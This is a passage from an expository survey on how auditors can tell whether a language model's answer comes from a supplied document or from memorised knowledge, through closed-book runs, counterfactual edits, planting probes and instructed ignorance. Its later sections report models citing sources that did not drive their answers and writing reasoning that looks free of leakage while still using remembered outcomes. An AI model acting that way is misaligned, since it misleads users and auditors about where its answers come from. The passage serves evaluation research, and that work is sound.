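Subtracting the closed-book accuracy corrects for what the model already knew. But when the model does as well without the context as with it, both formulas divide by zero. The researchers avoid this by computing them only on the version without the extra training, which the auditor of a finished model can't do.

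### Answers that need both sources

Joint dependence is easy to produce on purpose. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid a made-up sentence about Albert Camus's favourite thing in a long, unrelated text, then asked for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. To answer, the model has to recall who wrote the novel and then find the sentence about him. A closed-book run would fail, so the two-run test would indicate that the answer came from the text alone, even though the model also needed its memory to use the text.

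The researchers added up to three decoy sentences about other people, because a model can pick out the only sentence about anyone's favourite thing without remembering who wrote the book. With no decoys, Llama-3.1-70B scored 96% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 94%. With three decoys, Llama fell to 75% while Qwen rose to 99%. So at least some models very reliably combine the context with what they remember, and a test without decoys would have hidden the difference between Llama and Qwen.

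Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built questions of the same kind on a larger scale. In a simple example, the model is told that an invented person, Z-man, was born on Earth, and is asked for the shape of the planet where he was born. The researchers first checked that each model knew the missing fact. For one set of questions about invented people, the models could answer almost none without the context, because they could not infer the answers from the questions alone. The two-run test would classify all of those answers as relying on the context.

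In these experiments the researchers know which fact the model has to supply because they designed the question around it, but the auditor does not know which fact to look for. If the filing mentions forty customers, suppliers and lenders, the model might have stored facts about any of them.

### The same dispute in tests of textual inference

Researchers who study textual inference have argued about these problems since at least 2018, mostly with much smaller models. In their task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence long, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The premise is to the model what the filing is to the auditor.

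*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) describes a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, it did better than always giving the most common label, even though the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to a premise the classifier never saw. On SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs, it reached 69% accuracy, compared with 34% for the most common label. Crowd workers had written the SNLI hypotheses to fit a given label, and their choice of words often indicated which one. For example, "sleeping" and "cat" were common in contradictions.

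Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. Later experiments cast doubt on whether its success implies that models trained on the full pairs also ignore the premise, and on whether its failure implies that a dataset is sound.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, dealt with the failures. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the pair of code words gave away the label:

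| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A classifier that relies on the code words can do no better than chance when given one sentence, but it can be right every time when given both, without understanding either. Because the label depends jointly on the two code words, anyone relying on a removal test would wrongly conclude that the model had read the premise properly.

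Feng and colleagues then found a similar pattern in real data. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of those examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". No person would see a contradiction between the two, but in the training data people near cameras tend to be smiling. For the auditor, a changed answer therefore shows only that something in the filing mattered, which might have been the debt ratio or the company's name in a form that the model recognises.

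In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 examples that a weak model had answered correctly, either from one part of the input or from word patterns. They edited the rest of the input so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis said that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, and the edited premise put her in the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

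A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer and failed. A RoBERTa model trained on full pairs got 75–90% of the edited examples right for most kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A simpler model that looked at short word sequences scored 16% and 24% on the two halves of the test, so the edits had not just introduced new giveaway words. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input baseline is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is. Their result fits the fallback model well, because the hypothesis was often enough for a classifier that had nothing else, but the full model mostly used the premise when it had one.

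Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got a more mixed result on ten datasets. Instead of editing premises by hand, they swapped in a random premise from another example. They looked only at cases where the model had originally seen a relation between the two sentences, since a random premise should make that relation disappear. The share of predictions that changed was their measure of attentiveness:

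| Dataset | Task | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | textual inference | 97–100% |
| SQuAD2.0 | reading comprehension | 98–99.5% |
| MNLI | textual inference | 47–82% |

These ranges cover up to twelve models trained on each dataset. Partial-input baselines did well on both MNLI and the reading comprehension datasets, so their success did not predict which full models would fail to use the part of the input withheld from the baselines. When the baseline was weak, the full models mostly used that part.

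Accuracy did not predict attentiveness either. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy, but on MNLI its attentiveness fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three per label. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized the benchmark. High attentiveness is also limited as evidence, because a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would change its answer when the premise changes.

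The dispute has continued with reasoning models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave such models a test's answer options without the questions. Reasoning before answering raised their accuracy in about half of the comparisons, and some of the written reasoning worked out what the missing question must have been. They argue that success on partial input isn't always a flaw. The auditor's question could give similar clues. Someone who asks whether a company will repay its loans probably has a reason to doubt it, and a model could infer "no" from that without any memory of the company.

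A partial-input baseline is a separate model trained on half of the input, so it shows what that half reveals but gives little evidence about the model that people use. A closed-book run tests that model. Elazar and colleagues considered testing their own classifiers this way but rejected the idea because the classifiers had only ever seen complete pairs. A strange answer to half a pair could mean that the model relied on the missing half, or just that the input was unfamiliar.

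### Removal also changes how the model behaves

Modern language models have been trained on questions without documents, so a closed-book run departs less from their training than half a pair did for those classifiers. But *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models abstain less often when they have retrieved text. Removing the filing could therefore change the answer by making the model more likely to abstain, even if the filing contained nothing useful.

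Context can also stop a model from using what it knows. Cheng and colleagues tested this with their benchmark, EchoQA. They asked six models factual questions and, for each model, kept only the questions it got right. Then they asked those questions again with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. They instructed the models to combine the information with their own knowledge, and included "unknown" as an option. Five of the six models chose "unknown" for 48–81% of the questions. The sixth, OpenAI's o1, did so for only 6%. When the researchers instructed the models to write down their own knowledge first, the rate fell below 5% for all six.

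Even useful context had this effect. On science questions that needed both sources, Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" 24% of the time without context and 63% of the time with a helpful passage. The researchers read 200 cases in which the model answered correctly without the passage but failed with it. In 93.5% of these cases, the model relied on the passage and the answer options, and its responses even cited a lack of information.

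These results make the fallback model more plausible. If the filing suppresses the memory of the bankruptcy, removing the filing brings the memory back, and the closed-book run measures a memory that was inactive in the full run. The unchanged answer would then be a false positive for reliance on that memory in the full run.

The effect is probably less general than some later work implies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) calls it the "suppression baseline". It cites Cheng and colleagues for the claim that irrelevant context makes models disregard known answers in over 60% of cases, across three domains of knowledge. In Cheng and colleagues' paper, that figure is for scientific knowledge, and o1 was an exception in the factual test.

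In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) found a much smaller average effect in newer models. He tested six models on 125 questions, with facts from a knowledge graph as the context, and scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.299 with no facts, and 0.231 when they were given facts from a different question and allowed to use their own knowledge. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did slightly better with the wrong facts than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their score. The two conditions used different prompts, which may explain some or all of the average difference. Still, the models differed enough that an auditor should measure suppression on the model being audited instead of assuming it.

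### The effect of instructions

Canedo found that the instructions had a far larger effect. Developers often tell a model to answer using only the documents it receives. When Canedo gave the models this instruction along with a note that no facts were available, their F1 fell from 0.299 to 0.035. A reworded instruction lowered it to 0.019. The models evidently knew many of the answers but did not give them.

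This had already misled Canedo once. In an earlier comparison, only the runs with facts had the strict instruction, since it seemed pointless to say "use only the facts" when there were none. The facts then seemed to lower F1 by 0.338 on questions that required four steps of reasoning. When both sets of runs had the strict instruction, the facts raised F1 on these questions by 0.147. There were only 12 such questions, so the gain may be due to chance, but the apparent harm was gone and Canedo retracted the finding.

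*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports an even starker case with a small Llama model. Without any context, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Fasolino concludes that context replaces the model's own knowledge instead of competing with it. However, Fasolino told the model to answer only from the context in the runs with passages, and to use its own knowledge in the closed-book runs. The experiment can't separate the effect of the passages from that of the instruction, and the instruction seems the more likely explanation. The 147 runs also cover only 37 different questions.

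The way the auditor handles instructions can cause either error. Suppose the full run includes an instruction to use only the filing. If the auditor removes the instruction along with the filing, the model can now answer from its memory of the bankruptcy, and the unchanged answer may wrongly suggest that the full run relied on memory too. If the auditor keeps the instruction, the model may decline to answer, and the change makes the filing look essential whether or not memory contributed to the original answer.

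If the model follows the instruction and refuses to answer when the filing is removed, that is also weak evidence that its memory has no influence when the filing is present. The instruction stops the model from giving answers that the documents don't support. The filing does support "no", so the model can give the remembered answer and still appear to follow the instruction. The forecasting tests by Li, Wang and colleagues also showed that telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works.

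### Longer documents

So far, context has mostly suppressed memory, but Fu and colleagues found that models rely more on memory as the context gets longer. For each of two models, they collected 300 questions that the model always answered the same way from memory. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text, up to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 120,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. As the text grew, both models gave the remembered answer more often. At every length, both models also did better when the passage agreed with their memory, by up to 10 points for Llama.

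One explanation for both sets of results is that the models use memory only when they fail to find an answer in the context. The answer is easy to find in a short passage, so they don't use memory. They are more likely to miss it in a very long text. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Their finding on length comes from two small models, so it may not hold for current ones.

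They did find a related trade-off when they changed how the models track the position of words. The change helped the models find answers in long texts but made them recall less. When the text was entirely irrelevant, the modified models tended to extract a wrong answer from it instead of recalling the correct one.

Suppression that looks strong with three paragraphs may be weak with a whole annual filing, which can run to hundreds of pages. Removing the filing also makes the prompt much shorter, which itself affects the model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9–85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. A model might therefore reason better in the closed-book run simply because it has less to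 read.

### Controls for the closed-book run

These results call for three controls, which the auditor can run on the same question.

1. Matched instructions. Both runs should have the same instructions, apart from any sentence that announces the removal. A neutral instruction, which neither forbids nor encourages the use of memory, is the best default. If the product normally tells the model to use only the documents, the auditor should test the strict and the neutral wording, each with and without the filing. The strict pair shows how the product behaves, and the neutral closed-book run gives a better idea of what the model remembers.

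2. Length-matched neutral text. In an extra run, the auditor replaces the filing with unrelated text of the same length. Comparing this run with the full run shows the effect of the filing's content, and comparing it with simple deletion shows the effect of having any text at all. The replacement has to be truly unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of their random swaps by hand for each dataset, and had to drop SNLI because the expected label was right in only 70% of cases. Its captions are so alike that a random premise often seemed to describe the same person. Another company's filing would carry a similar risk, since the model might take its debt ratio as evidence.

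3. Silent and announced removal. The auditor should delete the filing once without comment and once with a plain statement that it is missing. GPT-5.1's scores in the earlier image tests depended on which method the researchers used, so a single version can mislead. The announcement should only say that the filing is unavailable. If it also asks for a guess or a new answer format, the auditor can't tell which change mattered.

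With several runs of each kind to average out the noise, the main patterns for the filing would be:

| Result without the filing | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| "No" after silent deletion, after announced deletion and with neutral text | Memory or clues in the question are enough, and unrelated text doesn't suppress them |
| "No" after both deletions, but not with neutral text | The model can answer without the filing, but other text suppresses the answer, so a fallback is more plausible |
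| "No" after silent deletion only | The answer depends on whether the model knows that the filing is missing, and it may be acting as if it had one |
| A different answer every time | The filing mattered, but the model may also have needed its memory |

Even the first pattern leaves overdetermination and a fallback equally possible, because the auditor has only varied whether the filing is present. To tell them apart, the auditor has to keep a filing in the prompt but change its contents so that it supports a different answer than the model's memory does.

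## Changing the evidence instead of removing it

The auditor can tell overdetermination from a fallback with a counterfactual edit, which changes the filing so that a different answer is correct but leaves the question unchanged. If the edited filing describes a healthy company, a model that relied on the filing should now answer yes, while one that relied on its memory of the bankruptcy should still answer no.

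### How to make the edit

Suppose the original filing gives a debt ratio of 92%. The auditor would proceed like this:

1. Find the fact that decides the answer, and everything in the filing that depends on it. Here that means the ratio, the balance sheet figures behind it, the interest costs and a sentence warning that the company may break its loan terms.
2. Choose a realistic new value that supports the opposite answer, such as 35%.
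3. Change every dependent mention to match, and nothing else. The company's name and the date stay the same, because the model needs them to recall the bankruptcy.
4. Check that the new filing supports only "yes". Whoever checks it should not have seen the model's answers.
5. Run the model again with the same question and instructions.

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed much the same steps for questions about scientific papers. A typical edit changed "improves" to "worsens", or a 4.2-point drop to a 0.4-point drop. Software checked that nothing in the edited paper still supported the old answer, and people reviewed every pair of documents used for testing. After testing began, the researchers discarded ambiguous pairs instead of repairing them, so nobody could adjust an edit to suit a result.

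The third step is easy to get wrong. When Abbas and colleagues first ran their citation test, they changed dates in the text of the passages but not in the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that took "2016" from the title seemed to be answering from memory. After they also edited the titles and dropped cases where the question contained the date, the share of claims that seemed to come from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

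The edit should also be small. *MemoReason* (2026) notes that rewriting whole passages can change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning a question requires. A model might then give a different answer because the new document is harder to read. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by paraphrasing the key evidence in one version without changing its meaning, and the auditor can do the same.

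The filing is harder to edit than a date, because no single number shows whether a company will repay its loans. Several people should read the edited filing without knowing the company's name, and the auditor should use it only if they agree that it supports the answer "yes".

### What the edit separates

With the edited filing in the prompt, the two sources disagree. The three causal models from the last section, and two simpler cases, then give these results:

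| How the model reached "no" | Filing removed | Filing edited |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: either source is enough | "no" | "no" |
| Memory alone: the model ignores the filing | "no" | "no" |
| Fallback: memory matters only without a filing | "no" | "yes" |
| Joint dependence: the model needs both | a different answer | a different answer |
| Filing alone: the model remembers nothing relevant | a different answer | a different answer |

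The edit separates a fallback from overdetermination, which removal cannot do. It doesn't separate joint dependence from reliance on the filing alone, but editing a different fact might. If the model's answer depends on remembering that the company's largest customer collapsed, replacing that customer's name with a healthy company's might change the answer even though the debt ratio is still 92%. However, the auditor would have to guess which name to replace.

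The table also assumes that one source wins outright. In a simple model that Xu and colleagues use, the two sources add up instead. Let u be how strongly memory favours "no" and v how strongly the filing does. Both are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "no" divided by the probability of "yes":

log-odds of "no" with the original filing = u + v

log-odds of "no" with the edited filing = u − v

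If u is 1 and v is 3, the probability of "no" is 0.98 with the original filing and 0.12 with the edited one. The answer changes even though memory contributed to it, so a changed answer shows only that the filing outweighed the memory.

If the auditor can measure the probabilities, the average of the two log-odds gives u, because v cancels. In this example, u is 1, the average of 4 and −2. For a pure fallback, u would be about 0. This works only if the edited filing supports "yes" as strongly as the original supported "no". Any clues in the question also contribute to u.

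Fallbacks seem to be common. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that their 7-billion-parameter model could also produce without any passages. A closed-book run alone would have flagged all of them. When the passages gave a different value, the model followed the passages for 191 claims and kept the remembered value for 29. These figures come from one small model and mostly concern dates, but they suggest that most flags from a closed-book run could be false alarms.

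### The edit creates a conflict

The original filing agreed with the model's memory, but the edited filing contradicts it, so the auditor is observing how the model handles a conflict that did not exist in the original run. The edit can miss hidden reliance on memory if the model uses its memory when the document agrees with it but defers to the document when they disagree. It can also produce a false alarm if the model relied entirely on the original filing but rejects the edited one because it looks wrong.

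Abbas and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model kept the original date more often when the edit was larger. It did so for 4.6% of claims when they moved dates by 2–5 years, 8.2% when they moved them by 18–40 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120–200 years. A model should reject an impossible date, so the smallest edits are the best guide to where the original answer came from.

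Some models flag the edited value as a possible error. The largest model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, was asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired. It gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates looked too high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its responses, this model repeated the planted value, stated the value it remembered and objected to the source. It still did so in 7.9% of responses when the dates were moved by only 2–5 years. These objections help the auditor because they reveal a memory that the model may not have mentioned in the original run.

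In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared plausible and implausible contradictions. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible passage gave Mars's gravity as the cause, and the implausible one gave a dance party. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. The model was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it knew, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. An absurd edit to the filing could therefore make the model look more reliant on memory than it is.

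Models don't reliably reject absurd evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions about heroin or a SIM card as about the original treatment. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's average rate of choosing "uncertain" was more than 13 percentage points higher than for the real treatments. Following an edit is evidence that a model used the document, but we don't always want models to follow edits.

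### Evidence bypass

Xu and colleagues used edited documents to study what happens when a small model learns from a larger one. In on-policy distillation, the small model (the student) writes answers, the larger model (the teacher) predicts each next token in them, and the student learns to match those predictions. The main student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion. The questions came from QASPER, which has 5,049 about 1,585 papers on language processing, and PeerQA, which has 579 from peer reviews of 208 papers.

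They call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original document and then gives the same answer after an edit has made it wrong:

bypass rate = questions where the model keeps its original answer after the edit ÷ questions it answered correctly before the edit

Training made the student more accurate on the original papers and less responsive to changes in them. These are the QASPER results, including those for a modified training method that I describe below as paired training:

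| QASPER, student with 4 billion parameters | Before training | Standard distillation | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Accuracy on a paraphrased paper | 48.7% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Bypass rate | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Correct abstention after deletion of the evidence | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
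| Claims that the paper supports | 69.8% | 57.0% | 65.4% |

Judged only by accuracy on the original papers, standard distillation appears to have improved the student. The paraphrase results show that the student had not simply become sensitive to any change in wording. The two bypass rates cover different sets of questions, because each counts only those the model first got right, but this can't explain the whole increase. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10% to 19%, while accuracy on the original papers rose by only 3.4 points.

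PeerQA showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The student's accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the original documents and fell by 2.6 points on the edited ones. On both datasets, a student with 1.7 billion parameters also got better on the original documents and worse on the edited ones.

The researchers then measured how strongly the untrained student preferred each original answer in a closed-book run, and divided the questions into four equal groups:

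| Closed-book preference for the original answer | Bypass before training | Standard distillation | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Third quarter | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 35% |

Distillation raised the bypass rate by 5 points where the student had little prior preference and by 20 points where it had a strong one. A closed-book preference therefore helps predict which answers will resist an edit, but it is far from decisive. Even in the strongest group, the untrained student kept its original answer only 29% of the time. The preference may also come from something other than memory of the paper, such as general patterns in the results researchers tend to report.

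### Training on pairs of documents

Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary training allows bypass. If each question in the training data comes with only one document, a model that has learned to answer from the question alone can make exactly the same predictions as a model that reads the document. Both then get the same score, so training does not favor the model that reads. If each question comes with two documents that support different answers, a model that ignores them can be right at most half the time.

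Their method, Evidence-Paired OPD (OPD stands for on-policy distillation), uses such pairs. The student learns from the teacher on both documents, with an additional penalty for each document:

penalty = max(0, 0.2 − score of the supported answer + score of the other answer)

An answer's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, and the penalty is zero once the supported answer's score leads by at least 0.2. Across both datasets and both student sizes, the penalty recovered 54–66% of the accuracy that standard distillation had lost on edited documents and kept 80–85% of the gain on the original documents. On QASPER, the 4-billion-parameter student still had a higher bypass rate than before any distillation.

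Adding the edited documents without the penalty lowered bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on those documents was only 38.5%, slightly below that of standard distillation. The student had stopped giving the old answer without learning to give the new one. The auditor should likewise check whether the model answers "yes" when given the edited filing, not just whether it stops answering "no".

Distillation can reduce bypass. When the researchers showed the teacher the exact passage that decided the answer, the student's accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6% and its bypass rate fell to 14.8%, lower than before training. This method requires someone to mark the decisive passage for every training question.

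If a model has trained on such edits, the test still measures whether it follows an edited document, but it is weaker evidence about how the model treats ordinary documents. The model may have learned to recognise this kind of edit, or to defer to a document only when it contradicts what the model remembers. Xu and colleagues tested on papers that were not in the training data, but edited them with the same procedure used in training. The better results on deleted evidence are more reassuring, because the penalty did not directly train the student to abstain.

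In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on one test of whether their written reasoning affects their answers, then evaluated them on similar tests. Scores on another test improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, so the gains often failed to carry over. One remedy is to keep part of the test out of training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used six kinds of cue for training and six others for testing. Developers could similarly train on changed numbers and test on reversed comparisons.

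### Correct and faithful citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement.

Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed. The reader sees the same text either way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a "critical, unverified assumption".

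Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization with the planting probe, which Khan and Bhuyan later repeated. They copied a few words from one of the model's statements into a passage the model had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again to see whether the citation moved to that passage.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. They did not run the same passages without the planted words, so the figures don't show how many of these citations the words caused.

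Khan and Bhuyan added that control in September 2026, using a much smaller model, and subtracted the second rate from the first:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

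The control showed that the 79–90% rate mentioned earlier, for passages the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, was misleading because it counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the statement they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11–20 points. For random passages from other questions, the control rate was 0.2%, so almost all of the raw effect came from the planting.

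In the main version, which used retrieved but uncited passages, citations followed the planted words for up to about one claim in seven on Wikipedia-based datasets. Search agents trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers did no better than their base model. The experiment could probably have detected an improvement of 7 points, but it might have missed smaller ones. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching to give every model the same passages, so the agents might cite differently in normal use. Still, the result makes sense, because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites.

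The planting probe measures whether a citation follows matching words, so it does not directly show that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned about Heath Ledger from the right article and then chosen its citation by similar wording. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the words, so a model told to cite its passages could be following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

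A counterfactual edit is better evidence of where an answer came from because it tests the answer instead of the citation. That difference helps explain why Abbas and colleagues attributed only 1.2–15.7% of claims to memory, while Wallat and colleagues reported rates of up to 57%. The auditor could use both tests on the filing. The edit shows whether the answer "no" depends on the debt ratio, and planting a few words from the answer in a paragraph about office leases shows whether the model's citations depend on wording alone.

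Khan and Bhuyan propose training models on the probe and penalizing them whenever a citation follows the planted words. This could make citations more reliable, but the probe would then have the same problem as the edited documents. Khan and Bhuyan always added the planted words to the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore the ends of passages.

### Instructions can decide which source wins

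The result of an edit also depends heavily on the instructions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports tests of five leading models on factual questions, such as who directed a film, together with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The study distinguishes three situations: the model sees only a document, the model has already stated its own answer before it sees the document, or the instructions say which source to use. The models gave the document's false answer at these rates:

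| Model | Told to use only the document | Document, no instruction | Document after its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 96% | 53% | 71% |

The first and last columns cover the same 100 questions with the same false documents, so the difference comes from the instructions. Gemini followed the document almost every time in the first three columns but resisted the false information when told to use its own knowledge, so one condition is not enough to judge whether a model can resist it.

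So if the auditor edits the filing and tells the model to "use only the filing", the model will probably answer "yes" even if memory helped produce its original "no". A changed answer is then weak evidence that memory played no part. An unchanged answer is much stronger evidence that the model relied on memory, because the model gave it despite both the edited filing and the instruction.

The results in the third column are a reason to use a new conversation for each run. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document less often once their own answer was in the conversation, especially for well-known facts. If the model has answered no before the auditor shows it the edited filing, it may repeat that answer to stay consistent, and the auditor could mistake this for reliance on memory.

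The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a real filing. The false documents were single sentences, many of the questions concerned film credits, and a few of the false answers were absurd, such as an ancient Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul. The instruction to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.2 was much worse at ignoring plausible passages in the tests by Sun and colleagues, which used longer passages and different prompts. An annual filing is longer still and looks more authoritative than a single sentence, so a model may be less likely to ignore it.

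## Removing the knowledge instead of the context

So far the auditor has changed the filing and left the model's memory alone. The complementary experiment keeps the filing and removes the knowledge, which supplies the run that the two-run test lacks. If the auditor could do this perfectly, the results would look like this:

| How the model reached "no" | Filing removed | Filing edited | Knowledge removed |
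|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: either source is enough | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Memory alone: the model ignores the filing | "no" | "no" | a different answer |
| Fallback: memory matters only without a filing | "no" | "yes" | "no" |
| Joint dependence: the model needs both | a different answer | a different answer | a different answer |
| Filing alone: the model remembers nothing relevant | a different answer | a different answer | "no" |

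With the new column, no two rows are the same. The column separates joint dependence from reliance on the filing alone, which removing or editing the filing can't do. The one remaining ambiguity is that a model with the reverse fallback, which uses the filing only when it has no memorized answer, would also match the first row.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, define the ideal comparison. Let θ(all) be the finished model's weights, and θ(t) the weights that the same training would have produced from text available by date t. Later knowledge affects the answer when:

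answer of θ(all) to the filing ≠ answer of θ(t) to the filing

One example is a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify the article as optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might classify it as negative. Nobody outside the developer can build θ(t), the version trained only on text up to time t, for a commercial model, so researchers use substitutes.

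### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest substitute for removing a model's knowledge is to tell the model to ignore it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues distinguish simulated ignorance, where a prompt tells the model to ignore everything after a given date, from true ignorance, where the outcome came after the model's training data ended. If the instruction worked, models would forecast about equally well in both conditions.

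Nine models answered yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models and 276 after the latest. That makes 477, the number in the abstract, so the figure of 470 in the paper's description of the data is probably a mistake. Some models have slightly fewer questions because of failed or malformed responses. The models were told to use only what people knew before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes.

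The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. The measure of leakage is the difference between the two sets of questions:

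gap = average score on the later questions − average score on the earlier questions

The 52% mentioned earlier is the share of the gap that remained once the models had the instruction. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more deeply. In this respect, a bankruptcy that newspapers covered for weeks may be more like an election than a routine business figure.

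Asking the models to reason before answering made little difference once they had the instruction. The researchers also compared three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason with the six others:

| With the instruction | Reasoning-trained models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning free of forbidden references | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Reasoning free of logical errors | 99.4% | 96.7% |
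| Gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap when reasoning first | 0.097 | 0.067 |

Almost all the reasoning in both groups looked free of leakage, yet both groups still did better on the outcomes they had seen. This is good evidence that an auditor can't rule out leakage by reading the chain of thought. The evidence that reasoning training makes leakage worse is weaker, since the first group contains only three models.

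The averages are also more convincing than the individual cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, after estimating 10–20% from historical rates. Li and colleagues think the model was rationalizing an outcome it had learned in training, but a sensible person at the start of 2023 might also have said 4%.

### Whether the later questions were harder

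The earlier and later questions are different, so the gap could exist because the later ones were harder. Li and colleagues checked this using human forecasts on Metaculus from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The models' scores differed by about 0.13 in the same comparison. That figure seems to be the gap without the instruction, but the gaps with the instruction are still six to nine times the human gap.

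The human baseline is an imperfect comparison because people had current news. A model that obeyed the instruction would have to forecast events in 2025 from what people knew in 2022, which is harder than forecasting events in 2023. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from having to forecast further ahead.

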